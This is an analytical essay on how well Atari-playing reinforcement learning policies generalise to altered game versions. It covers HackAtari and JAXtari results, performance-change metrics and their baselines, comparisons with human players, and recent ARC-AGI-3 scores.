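How the researchers chose the regularisation strength is also a problem. They tried many settings on Freeway and looked for a balance between the default score and the zero-shot scores in modes 1 and 4. Scores from those two modes therefore influenced the network's design, even though it never trained on them. In the other games, which played no part in this search, the benefits were less consistent. Regularisation lowered the zero-shot score from 43.4 to 31.0 in a mode of Breakout that hides the bricks.

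Comparison with the constant action also distinguishes failures in the other games that might otherwise look alike. In the Breakout mode with hidden bricks, the unregularised policy scored 43.4, against 1.8 for the constant action and 67.6 for an agent trained in that mode, so the policy kept most of its skill. In a Space Invaders mode that hides the aliens, the frozen policy scored 179.0 and the constant action 174.6, so the policy had lost nearly all of its advantage.

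### A better policy partway through training

During training on default Freeway, the researchers saved the network every 500,000 frames and tested each copy in the other modes. Scores in mode 4 rose and then levelled off, while scores in mode 1 rose and then fell as the agent kept refining its play in the default mode. The mode 1 result is the usual pattern of overfitting, in which a learner keeps improving on its training data while getting worse elsewhere. This pattern was less clear in the other three games.

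The fall in score weakens the claim that training on default Freeway could not have produced a better policy for mode 1, because an earlier policy from the same run scored higher on that mode. A defender can answer that the later policy was better by the only measure used in training, and that nothing in the reward favoured stopping early.

The earlier policy may not have learned a more general way to cross roads, though. A policy that mostly holds the joystick up scores about 23 points in the default mode and 5 in mode 1. If it then learns to wait for particular patterns of cars, its default score can rise to 31 while its mode 1 score falls to zero. The drop in the curve might therefore reflect the loss of a crude habit that happened to transfer. Comparing the curve's peak with the score from always holding the joystick up would help distinguish the two explanations.

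With regularisation, the scores in the other modes kept rising through most of training. Stopping training at the peak is another possible remedy, but a researcher who uses mode 1 to choose the stopping point needs to run the final test on a different altered version.

### Measuring the drop across many games

A loss of 15 points is large in Freeway and trivial in Space Invaders, so researchers who combine games need a common measure. Blüml and colleagues use *performance change*, which first subtracts what a random player would score:

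$$PC = \frac{(S_{mod} - R_{mod}) - (S_{org} - R_{org})}{|S_{org} - R_{org}|}$$

Here $S$ is the policy's score, $R$ is the random player's score, and the labels refer to the modified and original games. A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the policy has dropped to the level of random play.

Take the DQN agent that scored 19 on normal Pong and −15 against the lazy opponent, and suppose that random play scores −20 in both versions. The agent's lead over random play shrinks from 39 points to 5, so

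$$PC = \frac{5 - 39}{39} \approx -0.87$$

The agent has lost 87% of its advantage. Without the subtraction, the drop would be 34 points out of 19, or 179%, which is meaningless.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. When the DQN policy in Freeway is compared with the constant action instead of the random player, its lead is 8.4 in the default mode and 8.3 in mode 4, a change of −1%, even though its raw score fell by half. Both figures are correct, but the −1% doesn't show how much more there was to gain in mode 4, where the retrained agent beat the constant action by 22.4.

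### When the scoring scale changes

Subtracting a random score corrects for points that anyone would get. It doesn't correct for a change in how much good play is worth. Suppose an alteration multiplies every reward by $k$ and changes nothing else. A frozen policy makes the same moves as before, both its score and the random score grow by the factor $k$, and for any policy that beats random play

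$$PC = \frac{k(S_{org} - R_{org}) - (S_{org} - R_{org})}{S_{org} - R_{org}} = k - 1$$

Doubling the rewards looks like a 100% improvement, and halving them looks like a 50% decline.

The scale can also change without a new reward rule. Machado and colleagues point out that an agent can score 21 in a full game of Pong but not if it starts late in the game. If an altered version starts at 10–10, a perfect policy wins by 11 points instead of 21, and a player that loses every point scores −11 instead of −21. With that player as the baseline, the perfect policy's lead shrinks from 42 to 22, so its performance change is −48% even though it still wins every point.

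Something similar happens in HERO, a game about rescuing miners from caves, whose mode 1 begins at level 5. DQN scored 9,034 in the default mode, while an agent trained on mode 1 averaged 1,425 in that mode. With the constant action as the baseline, that agent's score is a change of −85% from the default score, and the frozen policy's score of 82 is a change of −99.9%. The two changes differ by about 15 percentage points, although the agent trained on mode 1 scored 17 times as much as the frozen policy.

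Dividing by what a retrained agent achieves avoids this problem:

$$\text{share} = \frac{S_{mod} - R_{mod}}{T_{mod} - R_{mod}}$$

where $T_{mod}$ is the score of an agent trained on the altered version. Any change of scale now cancels out. With the constant action as $R_{mod}$, the frozen policy's share is about 0.5% in HERO's mode 1 and 37% in Freeway's mode 4. But the measure is only as good as the retraining. In Freeway's mode 1, where retraining failed, the formula divides −4.8 by −0.2 and credits a hopeless policy with 2,400%.

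Averaging raw scores from different games causes a related problem. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with temperatures. If the units are ignored, −32°C and 130°F average 49, while −10°C and 100°F average 45. Converted to Celsius, the averages are about 11 and 14, so the order is reversed. The paper suggests counting how often one agent outscores another in the same environment, which works whatever the scale but counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

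### JAXtari's zero-shot results

*JAXtari* measures performance change on a more varied set of alterations. Its games have editable source code, so it allows changes that HackAtari can't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Some edits change the rules before the game starts, and others adjust the game's state after each step.

For the zero-shot tests, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO for 10 million steps on each of 15 games, with three seeds per game, and ran each policy ten times on every altered version. Performance fell under most alterations. Some policies failed on simplified versions, and in several games changing only how objects looked was enough to cause failure.

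They summarised the results with the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of the values. This keeps a few extreme results from dominating, which matters when a policy barely beats random play on the original game, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. It can also hide real collapses. If a policy's results are −100% on two of eight alterations, −10% on four and 0% on the other two, the interquartile mean is −10%, while the ordinary mean is −30%.

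Delfosse and colleagues also report the absolute size of the changes, and take values that stay well above zero as a sign that scores consistently collapse. This is weak evidence, and the signed results are better, because random variation between games makes absolute changes positive even when an alteration has no effect, and a gain of 20% counts the same as a loss of 20%.

Some of the available alterations also change the scoring. The usual objective in Skiing is a fast time, with penalties for missed gates, but one alteration awards a point for each gate instead. Another gives the player two extra points in Pong for speeding up the ball. Performance change can't distinguish such a change of scale from a change in how well the policy plays. The researchers acknowledge that some modifications alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and they recommend reporting different kinds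 separately.

The policies were also trained without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the previous action and make memorised moves unreliable. Some policies may have depended on precise timing, so almost any disturbance could have lowered their scores. Running the same policies on the original games with sticky actions would help to check this. If the scores fell there too, the altered feature would not fully explain the drop on the altered games.

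The results are good evidence that many of these PPO policies depend on details of the original games. The benchmark's three standard measures (original score, altered score and performance change) don't show whether PPO could learn the altered versions. Training PPO on those versions would test this, and in JAXtari, training from pixels for 100 million steps takes about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

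### Testing a policy or testing an algorithm

The Arcade Learning Environment, the software that most researchers use to run the standard Atari benchmark, was built to test whether one learning algorithm could do well on dozens of games without game-specific information, not whether one policy could handle altered versions of a game. The algorithm normally learns each game from scratch and produces a separate policy for each. Machado and colleagues recommend adjusting the algorithm's settings on a few training games and then evaluating it on the rest, so the held-out test cases are whole games.

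Training and scoring an agent on the same game is a reasonable way to test whether a learning algorithm works across many games. An algorithm that learns 50 unfamiliar games has generalised across games, even if none of its 50 policies can handle a recoloured car. But its scores aren't evidence of how well those policies handle changes to their games. Blüml and colleagues also distinguish between developing a versatile algorithm and producing trained agents that cope with variations, and they study the second.

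Whiteson and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of overfitting. In *data overfitting*, the policy or other learned function fits its training data too closely. In *environment overfitting*, the learning algorithm is too closely tailored to the environment in which researchers evaluate it. Their extreme example uses Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. A designer could submit an "algorithm" that follows the known best policy from the start, and it would beat every program that actually learns.

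Their remedy is to draw the test environments from a distribution. In one experiment, they compared three versions of a learning algorithm on randomly altered copies of Mountain Car and two other simple problems. One version learned the range of its inputs as it ran, another used a fixed range wide enough for every copy, and a third was given the correct range in advance. On 100 new copies of each problem, the adaptive version clearly beat the fixed one and roughly matched the one given the correct range. Testing on a single environment would have hidden this advantage, because the designer could have looked up the range beforehand.

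Each agent in that experiment learned in every test environment, so the experiment tested algorithms and was not zero-shot. A zero-shot test can also provide evidence about an algorithm, but only about the kind of policy it tends to produce. The policy also depends on the network. In the comparison by Blüml and colleagues, IMPALA held up better than most agents, but it used a more complex network than the others, so the network may explain the result rather than the learning rule.

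Whether a policy is overfitted depends on what it is for. Whiteson and colleagues call an algorithm *fitted* if it suits its intended range of environments at the expense of others, and *overfitted* if it suits the evaluation at the expense of that range. Applied to policies, these definitions make the DQN agent well fitted if it is meant to play only default Freeway, and overfitted if it is also meant to play mode 4. That supports the objector's demand that testers state their target. But Whiteson and colleagues add that if the target is a single environment, there is no uncertainty for learning to reduce, so a planning method could do the job. Excusing the policy by narrowing its purpose to default Freeway therefore makes its score less interesting as evidence about learning.

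In 2011, some researchers considered data overfitting a minor concern in reinforcement learning because a simulator can supply unlimited fresh experience. Later work showed that policies still need to be tested for it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, found that agents overfitted to surprisingly large sets of training levels. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that agents could perform drastically differently in testing even when they had all earned the best possible reward in training. It also found that adding randomness to the games did not necessarily prevent or even reveal overfitting.

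### Situations that the developer did not anticipate

A policy can do well on an altered version because its developer prepared it for that version. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore separates two kinds of generalisation. *System-centric* generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not encountered. *Developer-aware* generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered.

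By this standard, Freeway's mode 1 was a stricter test for the ordinary DQN agent than for the regularised one. Neither had trained in that mode, but the regularised agent's developers had looked at scores from it when they chose the agent's settings. The Schema Network's success on altered Breakout is also mainly system-centric, because the same company designed both the system and the alterations. Any published collection of alterations loses some of its value once developers start to prepare for it. Whiteson and colleagues suggest keeping the test environments secret, but this requires a trusted third party and works best in one-off competitions.

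Chollet also argues that skill at a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or more training data. A program could store an enormous number of game situations with a good action for each, then take the action stored for the situation most like the current one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising at all. Chollet cites OpenAI Five, which beat top players at Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of the game. Within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

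Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. He built a puzzle benchmark around this definition, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on that benchmark, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. A frozen policy acquires no new skills, so a zero-shot test can't measure intelligence in this sense.

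The fine-tuning results come closer to doing so. After 10 million frames of training in Freeway's mode 1, the regularised network averaged 20.2 crossings, the unregularised one 2.9, and an agent starting from scratch 0.0. Before that training, the regularised and unregularised networks were only 5.6 crossings apart.

### What would show a lack of understanding

None of these comparisons alone can show that an agent lacks understanding. Mode 1 of Freeway is faster as well as different, so an agent might understand the aim of the game and still react too slowly. A good score doesn't prove understanding either, because a policy can pass one alteration using a shortcut that would fail on another. Comparing agents with people, as Blüml and colleagues did, helps rule out difficulty as the explanation for a low score, but it doesn't show what the policy has learned.

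Testing whether a policy understands Freeway is more informative if we first define understanding and work out what it predicts. If it means moving up when the next lane is clear, regardless of how the cars look or how fast they go, the policy should cross when the cars are black, when they change speed and when they are parked. It should also stop when someone puts a car directly in its way. A policy that passes only some of these tests has learned something narrower, and the pattern of passes and failures helps show what that is.

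## Whether human players are a fair standard

Blüml and colleagues compared their agents with people to rule out difficulty as the reason for the agents' low scores on altered games. The title of their paper says deep reinforcement learning agents "are not even close to Human Intelligence", though in a footnote they limit "intelligence" to the ability to adapt when a task gets simpler. The people kept learning during the test and had a lifetime of experience outside the game, so they may be an unfair standard for a frozen policy that has seen only one environment.

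### Why the experimenters chose simplifications

Tests on Freeway's faster modes couldn't fully distinguish the effect of added difficulty from the effect of a policy's reliance on something the alteration removed. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked for *simplifications*, alterations that leave human scores equal or higher. They reason that if people do at least as well as before and an agent's score collapses, the agent had been choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons.

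Human scores can show that an altered game is no harder for players who can rethink it as they play, but that doesn't mean it is no harder for a frozen policy. Removing the enemies from Seaquest, like removing the monkeys from Kangaroo, also removes a source of points. A person who notices this can look for another way to score, while a frozen policy has only the responses it learned in training.

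### The agents, the people and their scores

The study tested six networks that play from screen images: DQN, its variants MDQN, i-DQN and C51, plus PPO and IMPALA. Each had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. For the comparison with people, the researchers picked 15 games and one alteration of each.

The researchers recruited players aged 18 to 73 online and avoided professional gamers, who might do well at any game without adapting. Each person played one game. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes in a recorded session, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. They earned £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the researchers analysed 128 of them after excluding those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. The main text gives 128 in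 one place and 134 in another, without explaining the difference. Either figure means about nine people per game.

The table shows average scores on the original and altered versions for people and two of the networks.

| Game | Alteration | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Obelix replaces Asterix | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
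| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing | Player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | Cars are stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes are aligned and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
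| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
| Pong | Lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
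| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games and got worse on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. Measured relative to random play, IMPALA lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15, and the other networks did worse. Bowling counts as a loss even though IMPALA's raw score rose, because random play scores 90 on the altered version.

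IMPALA's more complex network may not explain why it held up better than PPO, because the appendix describes PPO's network as IMPALA-style too.

In Bank Heist, the new police cars chase the player constantly, but each robbery is worth more. For Ms. Pac-Man, Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired, since most had already done slightly worse in the first recorded session than in practice. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe route that didn't work in the new maze. If so, the human players were relying on a shortcut too. Relative to random play, people lost 37% of their performance in the new maze, while MDQN, the most robust network there, lost 67%. The researchers count the new maze as a simplification, although it doesn't meet their own definition of one.

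### Comparing changes and comparing scores

People started from much lower scores than most of the networks, which makes the changes hard to compare. In Boxing, PPO fell from 99, almost a knockout, to −1. People went from −3 to −1, slightly worse than random play on both versions. PPO's policy clearly depended on the player's colour, but people had no skill to lose, so their result isn't evidence that they adapt better.

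On seven of the altered games, at least one of the six networks still outscored people. IMPALA won altered Pong by six points on average, while people lost it by twelve. In the altered version of Space Invaders, all six networks outscored the average participant.

People scored far more than every network on five altered games: Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. These are the study's most striking results, but every alteration except Frostbite's also changes where points come from. In Frostbite, the player's task is the same except that the ice floes no longer move, and the networks scored between 0 and 198, against 7,540 for people. Freeway is similar, except that one network, IMPALA, handles the alteration.

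Some of the human gains also come partly from changes in scoring. Random play earns 219 points in Asterix and 2,063 in the version with Obelix, so items in the Obelix version are probably worth several times more. That would account for much of the fifteenfold rise in human scores.

### Practice and first attempts

Everyone played the altered version last, after about half an hour on the original. Beginners improve quickly, so their scores might have risen even without the alteration. Tiredness would have the opposite effect. The researchers could have separated these effects from the effect of the alteration by having a second group play the original for the final 15 minutes.

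Without such a group, the small gains mean little. The 95% confidence intervals for human scores on the two versions overlap on nine games, including Pong and Space Invaders, but not on Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid or Seaquest. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores.

People could also adapt during their 15 minutes on the altered version. A game of Freeway lasts 2 minutes and 16 seconds, so they had time for six full games. Their first game would be the closest match to a zero-shot test, but Blüml and colleagues don't report first-game scores separately. They use each person's interquartile mean, so a poor first attempt may not count. Their software recorded every action and reward, so first-game scores should be recoverable from the logs.

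Participants may also have known about the modifications beforehand. The sample information page for Freeway explains the aim of the game and states that all cars are stopped. But the consent form mentions "unknown changes", and the researchers later asked participants what they thought the modification was, so it's unclear how much they knew. The frozen policies received no information about the aim or the modifications.

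Letting the agents also learn for 15 minutes would probably not have helped them much, because that is only 54,000 frames. In Farebrother and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the unregularised DQN network still played a new mode of Freeway badly after 10 million frames. People therefore do adapt faster, but a zero-shot test isn't meant to measure learning speed.

### Agents that receive objects

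People see a screen as a set of objects, so Blüml and colleagues also tested PPO agents that receive object-based input. Besides SCoBots and the agents with object masks, they tested agents with *binary masks*, which show where the objects are but not their colours, and agents given a list of objects and their positions.

These agents did much better with new colours. When the paddle and ball in Breakout turned red, ordinary PPO fell from 391 points to 4, PPO with object masks from 216 to 99, and PPO with binary masks from 259 to 256. The design almost guarantees the last result, because a binary mask looks the same whatever colour the object is.

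The agents still failed under most changes to gameplay. When the cars in Freeway were stopped, the agents with object masks and binary masks made no crossings. When the dangers were removed from Kangaroo, the agent with binary masks fell from 8,425 points to 0. The SCoBots agents, which use decision trees, did best, losing less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Some of this robustness may reflect lower starting scores, since an agent that plays the original game badly has less to lose.

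An agent can know where the objects are without knowing what to do with them. For example, it can have a perfect list of cars and still have learned to move only when one of them reaches a certain spot.

### What people know before they start

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on knowledge they bring to a new game. Without being told the goal, players had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers changed the game's appearance to remove one kind of familiar cue at a time, keeping the layout, rewards and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

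| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks replace familiar objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Coloured blocks everywhere hide which ones matter | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

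In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of the 120 did. Many players of the hardest version said they could finish it only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25.

Familiar physics and controls mattered too. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about 3 minutes, and reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. When ladders looked normal but required an unusual sequence of keys, people took 3.6 minutes, twice as long as in the unaltered game.

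The researchers trained a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game to check that they hadn't simply made the picture more complicated. The agent, which was designed to seek out new situations and started with no knowledge of games, learned about equally fast with plain blocks, hidden objects or misleading empty space. It took nearly twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute the slowdown to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

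The difficulty of a game therefore depends on the player as well as the rules. HackAtari's alterations mostly leave familiar cues in place, since a parked car still looks like a car. Dubey and colleagues' alterations remove those cues, which makes the games harder for people but barely affects an agent that learns from scratch. An experimenter could make either people or agents look more adaptable by choosing the right alterations. But Dubey and colleagues' agent learned each version from scratch, so their result concerns learning algorithms rather than trained policies. A frozen policy would probably fail on the redrawn games as well.

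Human expectations can also hurt performance. In one small game with a robot and a princess, all 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A randomly moving agent found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much. Dubey and colleagues also report in *Human-level but not human-like* that people finished a game faster when they could see only their own position than when the picture blocked their usual cues.

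### Performance and competence

A player can score low for reasons that have little to do with what it knows. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies to this problem a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Babies, for example, have poor control of their hands and drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float, which suggests that they expect things to fall.

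Removing an obstacle can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one sign language instead. It learned some signs but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone recommends three ways to make a comparison "species-fair":

- **Give machines human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier without people noticing. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered pictures began to fool people too.
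- **Give people machine limits.** Some classifiers label patterns of visual noise as familiar objects. People who had to choose from the machine's own labels agreed with it more often than chance would predict.
- **Adapt the task to each side.** People recognise a small piece of a picture until it shrinks past a critical size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, until researchers let them choose their own pieces.

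HackAtari's comparison doesn't fully meet the second recommendation. A closer match would give people one attempt, no description of the change, and pictures without familiar cues. The policies also had frozen weights, a limit the people didn't share.

But these limits don't explain every failure. On a road full of parked cars, a network still receives the screen as input and can choose "up", an action it used constantly in training. The controls and the time limit don't prevent it from crossing. It has no rule for using "up" in this situation, so it lacks competence in Firestone's sense.

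Such a gap may come from the training data rather than an inability to learn. Firestone describes image networks that labelled a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. The networks learned to use shape after researchers trained them on pictures in which texture was unhelpful. PPO likewise succeeded in Pong when it trained against the lazy opponent. Other gaps persist even with relevant training. Nine image networks trained to judge whether two shapes were the same stayed at or near chance, although people find the task trivial.

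The human scores also need scrutiny. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, notes that the "professional" scores in DQN's best-known comparison seem to come from one tester, who probably wasn't an expert at any of the games. The tester scored 3,035 in Kangaroo, while a community record is 47,800. HackAtari uses the tester's score as its expert score for Kangaroo. PPO scored 13,525 on the original game, which is more than four times the tester's score but less than a third of the record.

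Madan suggests comparing agents with people who can slow the game down and time each button press exactly. Their scores would depend less on reflexes and more on strategy. On an altered game, this would help show whether players fail because they don't know what to do or because they can't do it fast enough.

*Anthropofabulation* is the mistake of judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this mistake threatens comparisons between people and neural networks. The Ms. Pac-Man result helps correct the inflated idea, because people adapted imperfectly to a maze they could see in full.

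### What the human result still proves

A defender of the test can accept all of this and still argue from the human scores that general knowledge and a little practice are enough to handle most of the alterations. After half an hour with the original game, people could match or beat their earlier scores in most of the altered games. On this view, stopping the cars is a fairer alteration than reversing the joystick without warning, which neither people nor the policy could have anticipated.

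This reply answers only part of the objection. According to the objection, a test is fair only if the test-taker could have known the right answer, and the agents didn't have people's general knowledge. Dubey and colleagues' results make it doubtful that people would have done well without that knowledge. The human scores show that the altered games are playable, but they can't show that one game contains enough information to learn how to play its altered versions.

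Better evidence on that point comes from the agents that succeeded, such as IMPALA with the stopped cars and PPO with object masks against the lazy opponent. Their designers chose the networks and inputs, but neither agent had experience of other games. So an agent can pass at least these two altered versions without a human's lifetime of experience.

### Agents with broad prior training

Large AI models can now also bring broad knowledge to a game, because they have trained on enormous amounts of text and other data. The best-known test of how they handle unfamiliar games is *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. Its puzzle games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The games are meant to require no language and only the basic knowledge that people acquire early in life. People can solve all of them, but leading AI systems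 scored below 1% in March 2026.

The scoring makes a more even comparison than HackAtari's, because it sets an agent's actions against those of people who are also playing for the first time. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula. If a game has $L$ levels and the agent completes the first $k$, its score is

$$\frac{2}{L(L+1)}\,\min\left(\frac{k(k+1)}{2},\ \sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,e_l\right), \qquad e_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

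where $h_l$ and $a_l$ are the numbers of actions that the human baseline and the agent needed on level $l$. Later levels count for more. An agent that completes every level but needs twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline on the first three of six levels and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or about 29%.

Scores rose very quickly during 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software adapted to the model. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the December results:

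| Model | Standard software | Adapted software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The gap between the columns illustrates the difference between performance and competence. The standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapted software also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

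Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the surrounding software. But keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no new information about the game, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted software seems fairer for comparing the model with people. The standard software is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

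The way a game is presented can matter just as much. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level, taking a median of 24 steps compared with 23 for people. The copies aren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial, but the result suggests much of the difficulty lay in reading the pictures.

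These results weaken any general claim that machines can't adapt to unfamiliar games as people do. They don't contradict HackAtari's findings about policies trained on a single game, because the newer models start with far more knowledge and can work out the rules as they play. Broad training wasn't enough by itself, since the models that scored below 1% in March had it too.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) is impressed that the model builds symbolic descriptions of the games, but says the key open question is how robust this ability is. HackAtari's method could help answer it. Researchers could let people and models learn the same unfamiliar game, alter it without changing the solution, and compare their first attempts at the altered version.
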